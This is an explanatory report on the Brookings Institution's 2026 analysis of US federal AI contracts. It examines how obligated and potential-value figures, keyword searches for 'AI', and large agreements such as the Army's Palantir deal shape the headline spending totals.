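# The Brookings analysis of federal AI spending in 2026

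## The Brookings report and the federal contracting terms it uses

US federal agencies report the terms and amounts of their artificial intelligence (AI) contracts with outside firms to public databases. On 18 May 2026 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published an analysis of such records, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). They found that agencies had committed $7.2 billion under AI contracts, up from $675 million in the researchers' previous analysis. The contracts' potential value, which is the most they could be worth if agencies used every option and placed every order the terms allow, was $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion. The Defense Department held $90.7 billion of that potential value, or 98.9% by the paper's count. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had any AI contracts.

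Neither total is money the government has paid. Federal contracting has separate terms for money paid, money promised and money an agency may later promise, and the report's figures are easy to misread without them.

### Authors, data and earlier reports

James Denford is a professor of management at the Royal Military College of Canada, and Gregory Dawson teaches accountancy at Arizona State University. Kevin Desouza heads the graduate business school at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, according to *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a summary the three wrote for the technology company IBM. Brookings discloses that Amazon is one of its donors and attributes the findings to the authors alone.

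The authors got their contract records from Leadership Connect, a data company that serves people in policy and government procurement and has more than 40,000 users. The company consolidated the federal records, and the authors analysed the contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In a 2024 radio interview, Federal News Network's *Lots of talk about AI, but are agencies spending money on it?*, Dawson said that the company had provided all of the data. Leadership Connect calls Brookings its partner.

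The series began on 22 September 2022 with Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, by the same three authors. They found a scattered market in which 307 vendors shared 474 contracts in the main category of work, and 245 of them had just one. Many were small firms close to the agency they served. Edwards (2022), in *Brookings Institution Issues Analysis of Federal AI Spending*, highlighted the authors' main inference, that so many small research contracts meant the government was still experimenting. The authors thought this was a sensible way to manage risk, but they worried that China would pull further ahead by backing a few projects heavily. They also expected large contractors to move in quickly.

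*The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, by Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), followed on 26 March 2024. Jacob Larson, a researcher at Arizona State, had joined the original three authors. The four pointed to larger contractors, such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Lockheed Martin, and to many big new agreements as evidence of a shift from trying AI out to putting it to use. The Defense Department's share of potential value had risen from 76% to 95%. Larson and colleagues also began to separate committed money, which they treated as a sign of current investment, from potential value, which they treated as a sign of "future appetite".

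### One contract from award to payment

Suppose an Army office wants software that can spot corrosion in photographs of helicopter blades. The contract in this example is invented, but it follows the usual steps of federal contracting.

The purchase first needs a North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) code, which identifies the industry the work belongs to and begins with two digits for the sector. The Census Bureau places software designed to a client's specifications in sector 54 (professional, scientific and technical services) and the online distribution of software products in sector 51 (information). The Army wants a custom tool, so its contract gets a code beginning with 54. If it had bought a finished product over the internet, the code might have begun with 51. Denford and colleagues place 98% of federal AI spending in these two sectors. That figure is less informative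 than it sounds because sector 54 is very broad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sector 54* lists computer systems design and scientific research alongside law, accounting and architecture.

The Army does not yet know how many bases will want the software, so it signs a contract vehicle, an umbrella agreement that sets the terms and a spending ceiling now and leaves purchases to later orders. A common form is the "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, under which the agency guarantees the vendor a minimum amount of business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Indefinite Delivery, Indefinite Quantity Contracts* (2024). The agreement usually runs for a base period, with option years that the agency can use or decline. The Army's version has one base year and four option years, guarantees the firm $10,000 of work, and caps total orders at $30 million.

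The Army takes on an obligation of $10,000 on the day it signs the contract. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed itself to pay, whether or not it has paid yet. Under *Library of Congress* (2009), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency awarding a contract of this kind must record the guaranteed minimum as an obligation at the time of award, because it then has a fixed liability for that amount. The minimum can be far below the ceiling. GAO cited an earlier case in which it had accepted a guarantee of $2,500 for travel-agency services, although the maximum order was $150 million.

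The potential value on that same day is $30 million. For a plain contract, potential value is the price of the base period plus the price of every option. A vehicle has no such fixed total, so the federal procurement database records "the estimated value for all orders expected", as quoted in *Amount of Award, Federal Action Obligation, Non-Federal Funding Amount* (2015), from the Treasury and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In this example, the Army official enters the full ceiling as that estimate.

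Three months later, the Army orders a $2 million pilot at one base. The order obligates the $2 million and authorises the firm to start work. It also satisfies the guarantee, so the Army's total obligation is $2 million, not $2,010,000. The order gets its own record in the government's spending data, with an identification number that links it to the vehicle, as the *Federal Spending Guide* (2023) describes. If the Army had signed the same vehicle with several firms, it would have had to give each a fair chance to compete for the pilot.

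During the pilot, the Army drops one feature, and the final bill is $1.8 million. When the Treasury pays the bill, the $1.8 million becomes an outlay, which is money that has left the government. The Army then cancels the $200,000 it no longer needs, which accountants call a de-obligation.

| Step in the invented contract | Potential value | Obligated so far | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Army signs the vehicle | $30 million | $10,000 | $0 |
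| The Army orders the pilot | $30 million | $2 million | $0 |
| The Treasury pays the bill | $30 million | $2 million | $1.8 million |
| The Army cancels the remainder | $30 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

The Army can keep ordering until it reaches the ceiling if the pilot goes well, or let the option years lapse if it doesn't. If they lapse, the firm will have earned $1.8 million from a contract with a potential value of $30 million, which would not be irregular. The Congressional Research Service calculated that about 56% of the Defense Department's contract dollars, and 63% of other agencies', went through various kinds of contract vehicles in fiscal year 2024.

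The $7.2 billion in the Brookings headline is an "obligated" figure, and the $91.8 billion is a "potential value" figure. Denford and colleagues give no total for outlays, but they refer to all of it as spending. For example, they describe the Defense Department's 98.9% as a share of "the federal AI spend", although it is a share of potential value.

### Three batches of contracts

Denford and colleagues compare three sets of contracts, which they label 2022, 2024 and 2026 after the year of the report for which they collected each set. Each set starts where the previous one stopped.

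| Batch | Dates stated in the 2026 report | Approximate length | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 63 months | 472 |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 20 months | 489 |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 30 months | 1,743 |

So "2026" refers to a batch, not a budget year. The federal budget year runs from 1 October to 30 September, and the 2026 batch covers the end of budget year 2023, all of 2024 and 2025, and the first half of 2026. Denford and colleagues blur this distinction when they write of "the 2026 budget" and of a federal AI spending plan for 2026. The $7.2 billion is what agencies had committed under contracts that the authors date across roughly two and a half years, not a sum that Congress set aside for one year.

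The Brookings reports also differ somewhat in their accounts of the two older batches. Larson and colleagues ended the first batch in August 2022 and the second in August 2023, which would make the second twelve months long instead of twenty. The original 2022 report counted 663 contracts, 504 of them with a dollar value, while both later reports count 472. It also put expenditure in sector 54 alone at more than $1 billion, while the later reports give the same batch a potential value of $355 million across all sectors. The later reports do not explain these revisions.

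Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) published another version of the count on 25 June 2026, in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. Its 2024 figure of 961 contracts is the sum of 472 and 489, so it is a running total. The paper presents it alongside 1,743, a figure that their May report describes as new contracts only.

### The authors' four claims

Denford and colleagues draw four main conclusions from these batches. First, federal AI contracting is growing rapidly, with committed money up 966% and potential value up 1,912% since the 2024 batch. Second, the Defense Department dominates it so much that they call all other agencies, in effect, a rounding error. Third, the market is maturing, because large vendors now hold much of the value and more contracts have a price agreed in advance, but they think it is not yet fully mature and that the government is still experimenting.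 Fourth, the contracts only partly fit the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy document of July 2025. They see strong support for the plan's aim of accelerating innovation, but much less that they can tie to its aims for infrastructure and international leadership.

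## Which contracts count as AI contracts

All four claims depend on which contracts were counted. Denford and colleagues counted a contract as an AI contract if its description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI", the rule the series had used since 2022. They don't mention dividing a contract's value between AI and other work, so a large computing contract whose description mentions AI once seems to add its whole value to the totals. A contract for pure AI research adds nothing if its description uses neither term.

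The description is a short text that an agency official enters in the contract record. Some descriptions run to several sentences, and others mean little to an outsider. SledAI's *AI Solutions Inc*, a commercial listing of one vendor's federal contracts, includes Defense Department purchases described as "Jaguar task order" and "USSF-12". GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2021) also warned that users of USAspending.gov, the government's spending website, needed help to tell whether a description covered the original purchase or a later change to it. The Treasury added separate labels for the two in July 2022, around the time the first Brookings batch closed.

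Leadership Connect's *Federal Spend* says customers can search contracts by keyword, NAICS code, agency and type of spending. The Brookings analysis does not explain how its search treated capital letters, full stops or vendor names. The search almost certainly looked for "AI" as a separate word, because the letters also occur in "maintenance", "training" and "aircraft", and including such words would have returned far more than 1,743 contracts. The analysis also does not mention anyone reading the matches to remove mistakes.

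### How search errors change the growth figure

A keyword search can include contracts that have nothing to do with AI, such as one whose description uses "AI" to mean avian influenza. These false positives make a batch's total too large. The search can also miss AI contracts whose descriptions contain neither term, and these false negatives make the total too small.

Growth is a different matter, because it compares two batches. If the search missed half of all AI spending in both, each total would be half what it should be and the growth rate would still be right. The trouble starts when the error rates change. Call the share of real AI spending that the search finds its "find rate", and the share of the search's total that really is AI its "accuracy". The total that the search reports is then the real total, multiplied by the find rate and divided by the accuracy. Dividing the later batch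 by the earlier one gives:

measured growth = real growth × (later find rate ÷ earlier find rate) × (earlier accuracy ÷ later accuracy)

Here growth means the later total divided by the earlier one. False positives in the earlier batch make growth look smaller than it was, while those in the later batch make it look larger. False negatives have the opposite effect, so growth looks too large if the search missed more in the earlier batch and too small if it missed more in the later one.

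Suppose agencies buy 1,000 AI systems at $1 million each in one period, and 1,000 more at the same price in the next. Officials write "AI" in 300 of the contract descriptions in the first period and in 600 in the second, because the term has become fashionable.

| | First period | Second period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real AI purchases | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0% |
| Purchases the search finds | $300 million | $600 million | 100% |

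Spending appears to have doubled, although agencies bought the same amount as before. If actual purchases had tripled, the search would have shown a sixfold rise.

Something like this plausibly happened between 2022 and 2026, but the Brookings analysis does not measure it. Its effect has a limit, since officials cannot mention AI in more than 100% of AI contracts. Obligations in the 2026 batch were about 10.7 times those in the 2024 batch. For new wording alone to produce that increase, with accuracy unchanged, the 2024 search would have had to miss more than 90% of the AI money, even if the 2026 search missed none. But if the find rate only doubled, the real growth in obligations was still much smaller than it appeared, at about 430% rather than 966%.

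### Vendors with "AI" in their names

The early data strongly suggest that some contracts were false positives. Brookings reported that only three of the 307 vendors in the main category of the 2022 report had more than five contracts: AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. The shared "AI" at the start of their names is unlikely to be a coincidence, especially given what the companies sell.

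Larson and colleagues attributed 69 of the 472 contracts in the first batch, or 15%, to AI Solutions, a Maryland aerospace company that writes its name "a.i. solutions". Its founder, Bob Sperling, released FreeFlyer, a program for astrodynamics (the study of how spacecraft move), in 1992 and incorporated the business in 1996. The company also supports NASA's rocket launches and does quality assurance for the Missile Defense Agency. Its company history, in *Who We Are*, contains no mention of artificial intelligence.

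AI Signal Research is an engineering contractor in Huntsville, Alabama. It began by analysing vibrations in the Space Shuttle's main engine and later moved into testing, logistics, program management and personnel work, according to the Huntsville Chamber's *AI Signal Research, Inc*. SpaceNews reported that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center hired the company under an older contract, worth up to $39 million, to support human resources, education programs and public exhibits.

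AI Biosciences makes medical tests and products that detect biological agents, according to Inknowvation's *AI Biosciences Inc*. In July 2022 it started work on a $166,499 NASA award for a hand-held squeegee that collects samples from surfaces in microgravity. The project summary in Inknowvation's *A Microgravity-Compatible Handheld Squeegee-Aspirator Surface Sampler (SASS)* opens by naming the firm. If an official pasted a summary like that into the contract description, a keyword search for "AI" would match the firm's name and count the award as an AI contract.

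Brookings does not publish the individual records, so it is unclear whether its search matched these firms' names. Some of their contracts may also have involved real AI work. One possible match is NASA's 2021 renewal of 64 FreeFlyer maintenance agreements for $250,536. The description in SAM Daily's *FY21 Renewal Standalone for FreeFlyer Software Licenses* (2021) included the name "a.i. Solutions, Inc.", which a search that ignored full stops would have matched.

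Other records make it less clear how the search could have reached 69. SledAI displays 12 descriptions from fiscal year 2024 for the company, and only one contains its name. If officials wrote descriptions the same way in earlier years, a search of descriptions alone would have found few of the company's contracts, which suggests that the first search also covered vendor names. But it did not capture everything the company sold. SpaceNews reported a potential value of $387.6 million for a launch-support contract that the company began for NASA in February 2017. The whole first batch had a potential value of only $355 million, so it can't have included that contract at its full value.

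The company had far fewer contracts in the second batch. Larson and colleagues found only three vendors with four or more, and AI Solutions was not among them, although it was still selling FreeFlyer to NASA in fiscal year 2024. The search, or the cleaning of its results, may have changed between the two batches.

If the 69 AI Solutions contracts are false positives, they inflate the starting point and make later growth look smaller. Without them, the first batch would shrink to 403 contracts, and the number of contracts would have grown by 21% in the second batch instead of 4%. Growth in dollars probably looks smaller too. AI Signal Research was the top vendor of the first batch by potential value, and Larson and colleagues found that one vendor in that batch had more than $50 million. If that vendor was AI Signal Research, the rest of the batch would be worth at most $305 million, and potential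 value would have grown at least 15-fold by the second batch instead of 13-fold. The headline rates of 966% and 1,912% start from 2024, so false positives in the first batch affect them only if the 2024 totals still include first-batch contracts.

The claim of rapid growth survives this problem, but the early picture of the market is less reliable. The 2022 report put 17% of the contracts in its main category with NASA, which is about 81 contracts, and AI Solutions held 56 of them. On those figures, roughly seven in ten of the NASA contracts counted as AI went to a company known for orbit software, which may also help explain the later fall in NASA's count. The report also remarks on how many AI vendors had offices near their federal customers. AI Solutions opened its first office near NASA's Goddard center, and AI Signal Research is in the same city as NASA's Marshall center, so this pattern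 may reflect where aerospace contractors locate more than anything about AI.

### AI contracts described in other words

Most modern AI is based on machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The Brookings analysis would not count a contract for "machine learning to predict engine failures" unless the description also contained one of the two required terms. It would also leave out many contracts for data platforms and cloud computing, which agencies often use to run AI.

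In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gave a sense of how many contracts fall into this grey area. Working with the data company Govini, CSET found 827 contracts that mentioned Microsoft's Azure cloud platform in their title or description. Azure includes machine-learning tools, but an agency can also use it just to store files, so 827 is not a count of missed AI contracts. CSET also found 54 contracts with DataRobot, which sells software for building and monitoring machine-learning models. These are much more likely to be AI purchases, however officials described them.

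In a review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found cases in which companies introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. In such cases, an official could correctly record the original need, such as processing claims or inspecting parts, without mentioning AI.

The description of a single large contract can also change the total substantially. In December 2022 the Defense Department awarded the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability, a $9 billion cloud contract shared among Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The award falls within the period covered by the second Brookings batch, whose entire potential value was $4.6 billion, so the Brookings analysis cannot have counted the contract at its full ceiling. If an official had put "AI" in the contract's description, the batch's potential value would have roughly tripled, and the growth from 2024 to 2026 would have fallen from 1,912% to under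 600%. Counting the full ceiling and leaving the contract out would both be inaccurate, since it pays for ordinary computing as well as AI. The growth rate for potential value is more sensitive to such choices than the rate for obligations, because a contract's ceiling enters the data all at once while obligations accumulate order by order.

### The $200 million agreements with frontier AI companies

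In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which build the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025). It is unclear whether the Brookings data include these agreements, though one might expect them to be the easiest AI contracts in government to find.

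These agreements are Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs), which are common in defense prototyping and exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement. According to the official notices, each agreement has a value of $200 million, of which the Department of Defense obligated only $1,999,998 at the start. The department published the notice for OpenAI in June and the others in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists a company called AIQ Phase where the AI office's announcement lists xAI.

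The agreements fall within the dates of the 2026 batch, and their wording would not have excluded them, since all three descriptions would match a search for the word "AI". The federal record for OpenAI's agreement, reproduced in the commercial database HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, begins "Open ai frontier ai prototype". Anthropic's agreement is described as "Frontier AI Anthropic prototype" in HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, and AIQ Phase's description in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* follows the same pattern.

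However, these records do not contain the $200 million ceilings. They list the potential value of the Anthropic and AIQ Phase agreements as $1,999,998, the same as the money obligated. OpenAI's figure has since risen by one dollar. If the Brookings analysis included all four agreements at about $2 million each, they would add $8 million to potential value, not the $800 million that the public announcements suggest. Even $800 million would be less than 1% of the $91.8 billion total, so the choice barely affects the headline figure. It does affect how to read "potential value", because officials recorded a hundredth of the ceiling for these agreements.

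Leadership Connect's data may or may not include OTAs, depending on where the company gets its records. Jeff Arkin, a director at GAO, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the Defense Department had reported $77.5 billion in OTAs from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 to SAM.gov, the government's procurement site, but not to USAspending.gov. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026) explains that the two offices that oversee spending data disagree about how agencies should report OTAs. OMB has advised agencies to report them according to the kind of funding they most resemble, while the Treasury believes that agencies should not report them to USAspending.gov. A bill before Congress, the Stop Secret Spending Act, would require agencies to report them there.

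A dataset built from USAspending.gov, unlike one built from SAM.gov, would therefore miss most of this money. Arkin did not estimate how much of the $77.5 billion was for AI. If only 5% was, that would be $3.9 billion, over half of the obligations in the 2026 batch, though the two periods only partly overlap. Weak evidence suggests that the Brookings data do contain OTAs. Denford and colleagues mention a large number of contracts with no NAICS code, and the three HigherGov records have no code either. But officials can also leave the code off an ordinary contract, and 107 of the 663 contracts in the original 2022 report lacked one.

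Classified work is missing from any public count. Under the federal acquisition rules, which FindLaw reproduces, agencies do not enter a contract action in the procurement database if the required data would be classified or if reporting it would compromise national security. Military and intelligence agencies presumably buy some AI this way, so the published totals are too low by an unknown amount. The published growth figures could be too high or too low, because outsiders cannot tell whether classified purchases grew faster or slower than public ones. The Defense Department also withholds its ordinary contract records from the public for 90 days after signing. Some of its contracts from the last weeks of the 2026 batch, which ended in March, may not have been public when Brookings published its report on 18 May.

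### Two other ways to find AI contracts

CSET and Govini started from a similar idea but searched more widely. Their dataset contained 806 contracts that explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning, with $536 million in spending since 2005. CSET argued that technologies like AI span many industry codes and that experts need to check whether each contract is relevant. It then added searches for particular products, such as Azure, and vendors, such as DataRobot. This approach picks up contracts that never use the word "AI", but only for the products and firms the researchers think to look for, so the list needs constant updating. For example, a list from 2023 could sensibly have included DataRobot and might well have left out Anthropic.

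The largest vendor also differed between the two approaches. It was AI Signal Research in the first Brookings batch and ECS Federal in CSET's data. ECS Federal provides cloud, cybersecurity and AI services and had won more than $78 million over four contracts. The lists need not match, because CSET's data went back to 2005 and ran slightly later, but ECS Federal is more believable as the largest vendor. CSET warned that its total was probably too low because it left out services where AI was only one component or the text did not name AI.

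For its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank took a quite different approach, using OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to classify 6,127,564 procurement contracts. These came from its own records, the European Union's tender database and the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open procurement data. The dataset in the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* has 17,865 contracts that the model classified as being about AI and that had a valid income group, or about one in 343. The collections are international, so the result isn't an alternative count of US federal contracts, but the same method could be applied to those contracts. A language model can classify "machine learning to predict engine failures" as AI, distinguish it from a squeegee sold by AI Biosciences, and apply the same standard to every year.

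But such a model needs to be extremely accurate, because so few contracts are about AI. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the World Bank's other contracts, it would produce about 6,100 false positives, equal to a third of the final dataset. The World Bank's catalogue entry gives no error rate. A model is also no better than a keyword search when a contract's whole description is "USSF-12".

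The Brookings dataset is small enough to check by hand. At a minute per description, one person could read all 1,743 in about 29 hours and remove the obvious false positives. Finding the AI contracts that the search missed would take longer. A reviewer would have to draw a random sample of the contracts that did not match, look up what the agencies had bought, and repeat this for each batch to learn whether the share of AI contracts the search found had changed.

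## Money committed and money that might be spent

A federal contract record lists the money obligated so far and the most the contract could be worth. The headline figures of $7.2 billion and $91.8 billion are the sums of these two amounts across the 1,743 contracts that matched the Brookings search. The $91.8 billion includes the $7.2 billion that agencies have already committed. They may spend the other $84.6 billion later, but they have not committed to spending it.

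The General Services Administration's *Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS) Data Element Dictionary* (2025) sets the rules for both fields in the federal procurement database, which the agency runs. Officials must enter a potential value for every vehicle in the "Base and All Options Value" field, but they can leave the obligation field blank because agencies usually commit money through orders. The government's *Analyst's Guide to Federal Spending Data* measures spending by obligations and outlays, so by its standard the $91.8 billion is not a spending figure.

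### The share of potential value that agencies had committed

| Batch | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated | Not obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% | $94 million |
| 2024 | $675 million | $4.561 billion | 15% | $3.886 billion |
| 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% | $84.6 billion |

The 74% is the least certain of these shares because it depends on the revised totals for the first batch rather than those in the original 2022 report.

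The 2024 totals also include the first batch of contracts, because Larson and colleagues counted 657 contracts at the Defense Department alone, more than the 489 new contracts from all agencies. Subtracting the 2022 figures leaves about $414 million obligated out of $4.206 billion for the new contracts, or 10%. The 2026 totals seem to cover only new contracts, since NASA's count fell from 115 to 71 and a running total would not normally fall. Counted separately, the three batches have obligated shares of 74%, 10% and 8%, with nearly all of the drop between the first two.

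The share of value committed in individual contracts can be far from the overall 8%. If 100 contracts of $1 million each are fully committed and one contract vehicle with a $1 billion ceiling has no orders, the overall share is 9%. The 2026 batch is probably somewhat similar. Denford and colleagues report that order-dependent contracts, whose pricing method is chosen order by order, hold the "lion's share" of potential value. The procurement database allows that label only for vehicles, so most of the $91.8 billion is ceilings on future orders.

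The age of the contracts explains part of the drop. Agencies commit money over the life of a contract, so recent contracts will have a low share of their value committed even if agencies eventually use every dollar. If agencies signed five-year contracts at a steady rate and committed each contract's value evenly over its term, a batch collected over 63 months, like the first one, would have about 52% of its value committed on the last day. A 20-month batch would have 17%, and a 30-month batch 25%.

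Age could therefore explain much of the drop after 2022, but not why the 2026 share is so low. The 2026 batch covers a longer period than the 2024 batch, so its share should have been higher. Agencies may have signed their biggest contracts late in the period or given them longer terms. They may also have set ceilings far above what they planned to buy.

### The empty vehicles of 2024

Larson and colleagues found 226 new contracts with a maximum value of $15 million and 25 with a maximum of $30 million. None of them had any money obligated. Together their ceilings come to:

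(226 × $15 million) + (25 × $30 million) = $3.39 billion + $0.75 billion = $4.14 billion

That is about 98% of the $4.206 billion increase in potential value that the 2024 report announced, and it came from contracts that had been signed but had no other recorded commitments.

The 98% figure cannot be exactly right. It leaves only $66 million of potential value for the other 238 new contracts, but the same report lists $383 million of obligations under new contracts in sectors 54 and 51 alone. A contract's obligations should not exceed its potential value. Either some of the vehicles had lower ceilings than the report states, or the data understate the value of other contracts. If the $4.206 billion total is correct, the empty vehicles held at most 91% of it.

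The authors guessed that agencies had set up these vehicles at "the maximum signing authority value", the largest amount the responsible official could approve. If so, the ceilings reflect the limits on officials' authority more than the amount of AI that agencies wanted. Something like this is likely, because 226 independent estimates of an agency's needs would be unlikely to all come to $15 million.

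The zeros may be misleading too. GovTribe, a company that sells contract data, says in its guide *Federal Contract Award Data Hierarchy* that obligations appear on the records of orders, not on the parent vehicle. GSA's rules do allow an obligation on the vehicle itself, but many vehicles will show zero even after agencies have placed orders under them. The Brookings search would also have missed any order whose description did not mention AI. The Brookings reports do not explain whether Brookings traced orders back to their vehicles. If it did not, some of the 251 vehicles may already have been in use, and the 8% share for 2026 may be too low.

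### The Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir

Public records show the orders placed under one very large agreement. On 31 July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) announced an enterprise agreement with Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software. The agreement lasts up to ten years and replaces 75 contracts. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60. The Army expected to get volume discounts and stop paying resellers' fees. Other Defense Department agencies can also buy through the agreement. Total orders cannot exceed $10 billion.

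The Army has guaranteed Palantir far less than that. Danielle Moyer, who runs the Army contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, said in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) that the Army has to pay only an undisclosed minimum and does not necessarily plan to spend the full $10 billion. The ceiling leaves room for growth, she said, but if a competitor offers a better deal, "we can come off it without any repercussions".

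Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*, a commercial listing, shows 20 orders up to 30 December 2025, with $414.1 million obligated. More than half of that was for one order of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps military staff analyse intelligence and identify targets.

Later records show a higher total. According to Voidly, a website that republishes USAspending data, the Maven order had grown from $252.5 million to $270.1 million by 24 March 2026, and an order for Army Vantage, a data-analysis platform, had grown from $21.2 million to $68.9 million by February. Two new orders added $62.7 million in January, according to HigherGov, and $45.2 million in February. Obligations in these records total at least $587 million, or about 6% of the ceiling.

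That share is small, but the agreement was less than eight months old. About 6.5% of its ten years had passed, so the Army and other agencies were committing money at nearly the rate needed to reach the ceiling. They may not keep up that pace, because the agreement took over existing work at the start and the large Maven order runs until May 2029. Still, a low share of potential value is weak evidence that a ceiling is inflated unless it is also low for the time that has passed.

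The share of potential value already committed also depends heavily on whether a dataset records orders or their parent agreements. The January order had a potential value of $64.6 million, of which the government had already obligated 97%. A dataset of orders alone would show nearly all of the potential value as committed, while one with only the parent agreement might show almost none.

No source shows that the Brookings data include this agreement. HigherGov gives its official description as "Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions", which does not contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence". A search of descriptions for those terms should therefore have missed it, along with the Maven and Vantage orders, whose descriptions also lack both terms. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir among the firms that dominate total contract value, but the company has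 other federal contracts. If the agreement is in the data at its full ceiling, it makes up 11% of the $91.8 billion.

Such agreements can raise potential value even when agencies don't buy more. Suppose an agency buys $100 million of software a year through one-year contracts, then moves the same purchases to a ten-year contract. The contract's potential value rises from $100 million to $1 billion, but the agency still spends $100 million a year.

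The Army intends to use more such contracts. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, called the Palantir deal "one of many" in Nextgov's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025), and Moyer said that 10 to 15 others were under negotiation. On 13 March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) announced a contract worth up to $20 billion with the defense company Anduril, to replace more than 120 separate procurement actions. The Army again described the figure as a maximum, not an obligated amount. The contract falls within the dates of the 2026 batch, but there is no evidence that Brookings counted it either.

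### Ceilings that agencies may never reach

The best evidence on unused ceilings comes from outside AI. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, published a list of savings from contracts it said it had cancelled. According to *Making Sense of DOGE Contract Savings* by Deltek, a company that sells procurement data, DOGE appears to have based those savings on the "Base and All Options Value" field, which is also the source of potential value. The reporters and auditors who checked the list were therefore also testing how well potential value works as a measure of money.

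For two agreements, DOGE listed amounts far larger than what the government had spent or committed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that DOGE claimed $25 million in savings from an Agriculture Department agreement under which the vendor had drawn down only about $600,000. DOGE listed a total value of about $1.83 billion for a military health technology contract, but the government had obligated $62 million, or about 3%. Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026) reports that a GAO review found nobody had terminated that contract or reduced its value, so agencies could still use the rest.

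Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) came closer to the limit of one agreement. It had placed three orders totaling $3.5 million out of a possible $8 million, according to MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn't add up* (2025). The article compared the maximum to a large line of credit.

These contracts are a biased sample, because DOGE was looking for agreements to cancel, and a cancelled agreement can't go on to reach its ceiling. They still show that officials sometimes set ceilings many times higher than the orders that follow, so the $84.6 billion is not a reliable estimate of what vendors will receive.

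The ICE agreement's record also contained an error, listing the ceiling as $8 billion until an official corrected it to $8 million in January 2025, according to ABC7's *DOGE claims $55 billion in government cuts so far*. An error of that size in the 2024 batch would have raised its potential value from $4.6 billion to $12.6 billion. It would distort the $91.8 billion total less, but still noticeably. Obligations are less prone to such errors because they have to correspond to actual funds in an agency's accounts.

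### Counting the same ceiling more than once

Agencies often award the same contract vehicle to several firms. FPDS's *Multiple or Single Award IDV* field defines such a contract as one of several that result from a single solicitation. Each firm gets its own contract and record, but the firms may share one limit on total orders.

A recent federal contract guarantees the vendor $5,000 and sets a limit of $5 million on orders from all vendors combined, according to a record reproduced by G2Xchange, a contracting news and data service. If four firms held such contracts and each record listed the full $5 million, adding up the records would give $20 million, four times what the agency could order. The same mistake with the Defense Department's $9 billion cloud contract, which four companies share, would give $36 billion.

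This should not happen, because GSA tells officials to estimate the orders they expect under "this IDV", its term for the individual vehicle. The four firms' estimates should therefore add up to roughly the real total. But an official who thinks any of the four might win any given order could easily enter the shared limit on all four records.

Nothing published shows that this happened in the Brookings data. The authors do not mention checking for shared ceilings, and they have not released the records that would let someone else check. The 226 identical ceilings in the 2024 report could mean that a few programs each signed up dozens of firms on the same terms, or that each firm had a separate $15 million limit, in which case adding them up would be correct. The reports would need to list the parent solicitation for each contract to settle the matter.

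A total can also double-count by including both a vehicle and the orders under it. The Palantir agreement's $10 billion already covers the January order, so adding that order's $64.6 million would count the same purchase twice. DOGE made this mistake with the Agriculture Department agreement, listing the agreement and an order under it as two savings. In the Brookings data, this would probably have a smaller effect than shared ceilings, since orders are usually worth much less than the vehicle.

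Replaced contracts are harder to spot. The Army already had a Maven contract with Palantir when it signed the enterprise agreement, and had raised that contract's ceiling by $795 million two months earlier. HigherGov still listed the older contract as open in September 2025, with $292.7 million obligated and an ordering period until May 2029. If the Army has moved its Maven purchases to the new agreement, as the large Maven order suggests, it may never use the rest of the old ceiling. Counting both contracts would mean treating both ceilings as available.

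### Potential value as a sign of "future appetite"

Larson and colleagues defended potential value as a sign of "future appetite", with some justification. An agency that sets up a contract vehicle has done the paperwork that makes later purchases quick, which it would be unlikely to do for products it never expected to want. Counting only obligations would miss these preparations. It would have shown almost nothing of the Palantir agreement on the day the Army signed it, even though the agreement led to more than half a billion dollars in orders within eight months.

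The Brookings series also offers some support. Potential value rose sharply in 2024, and obligations rose sharply in the next batch, but the amounts do not match. The 2022 contracts had $94 million of unused potential value, and agencies then committed about $414 million under new contracts. The 2024 totals had $3.9 billion unused, and agencies then committed $7.2 billion. In both cases the new money came mostly or entirely from contracts that did not yet exist when Brookings measured the potential value. A high potential value may have been a sign that agencies were becoming more interested in AI, but it did not predict how much they would spend or through which contracts.

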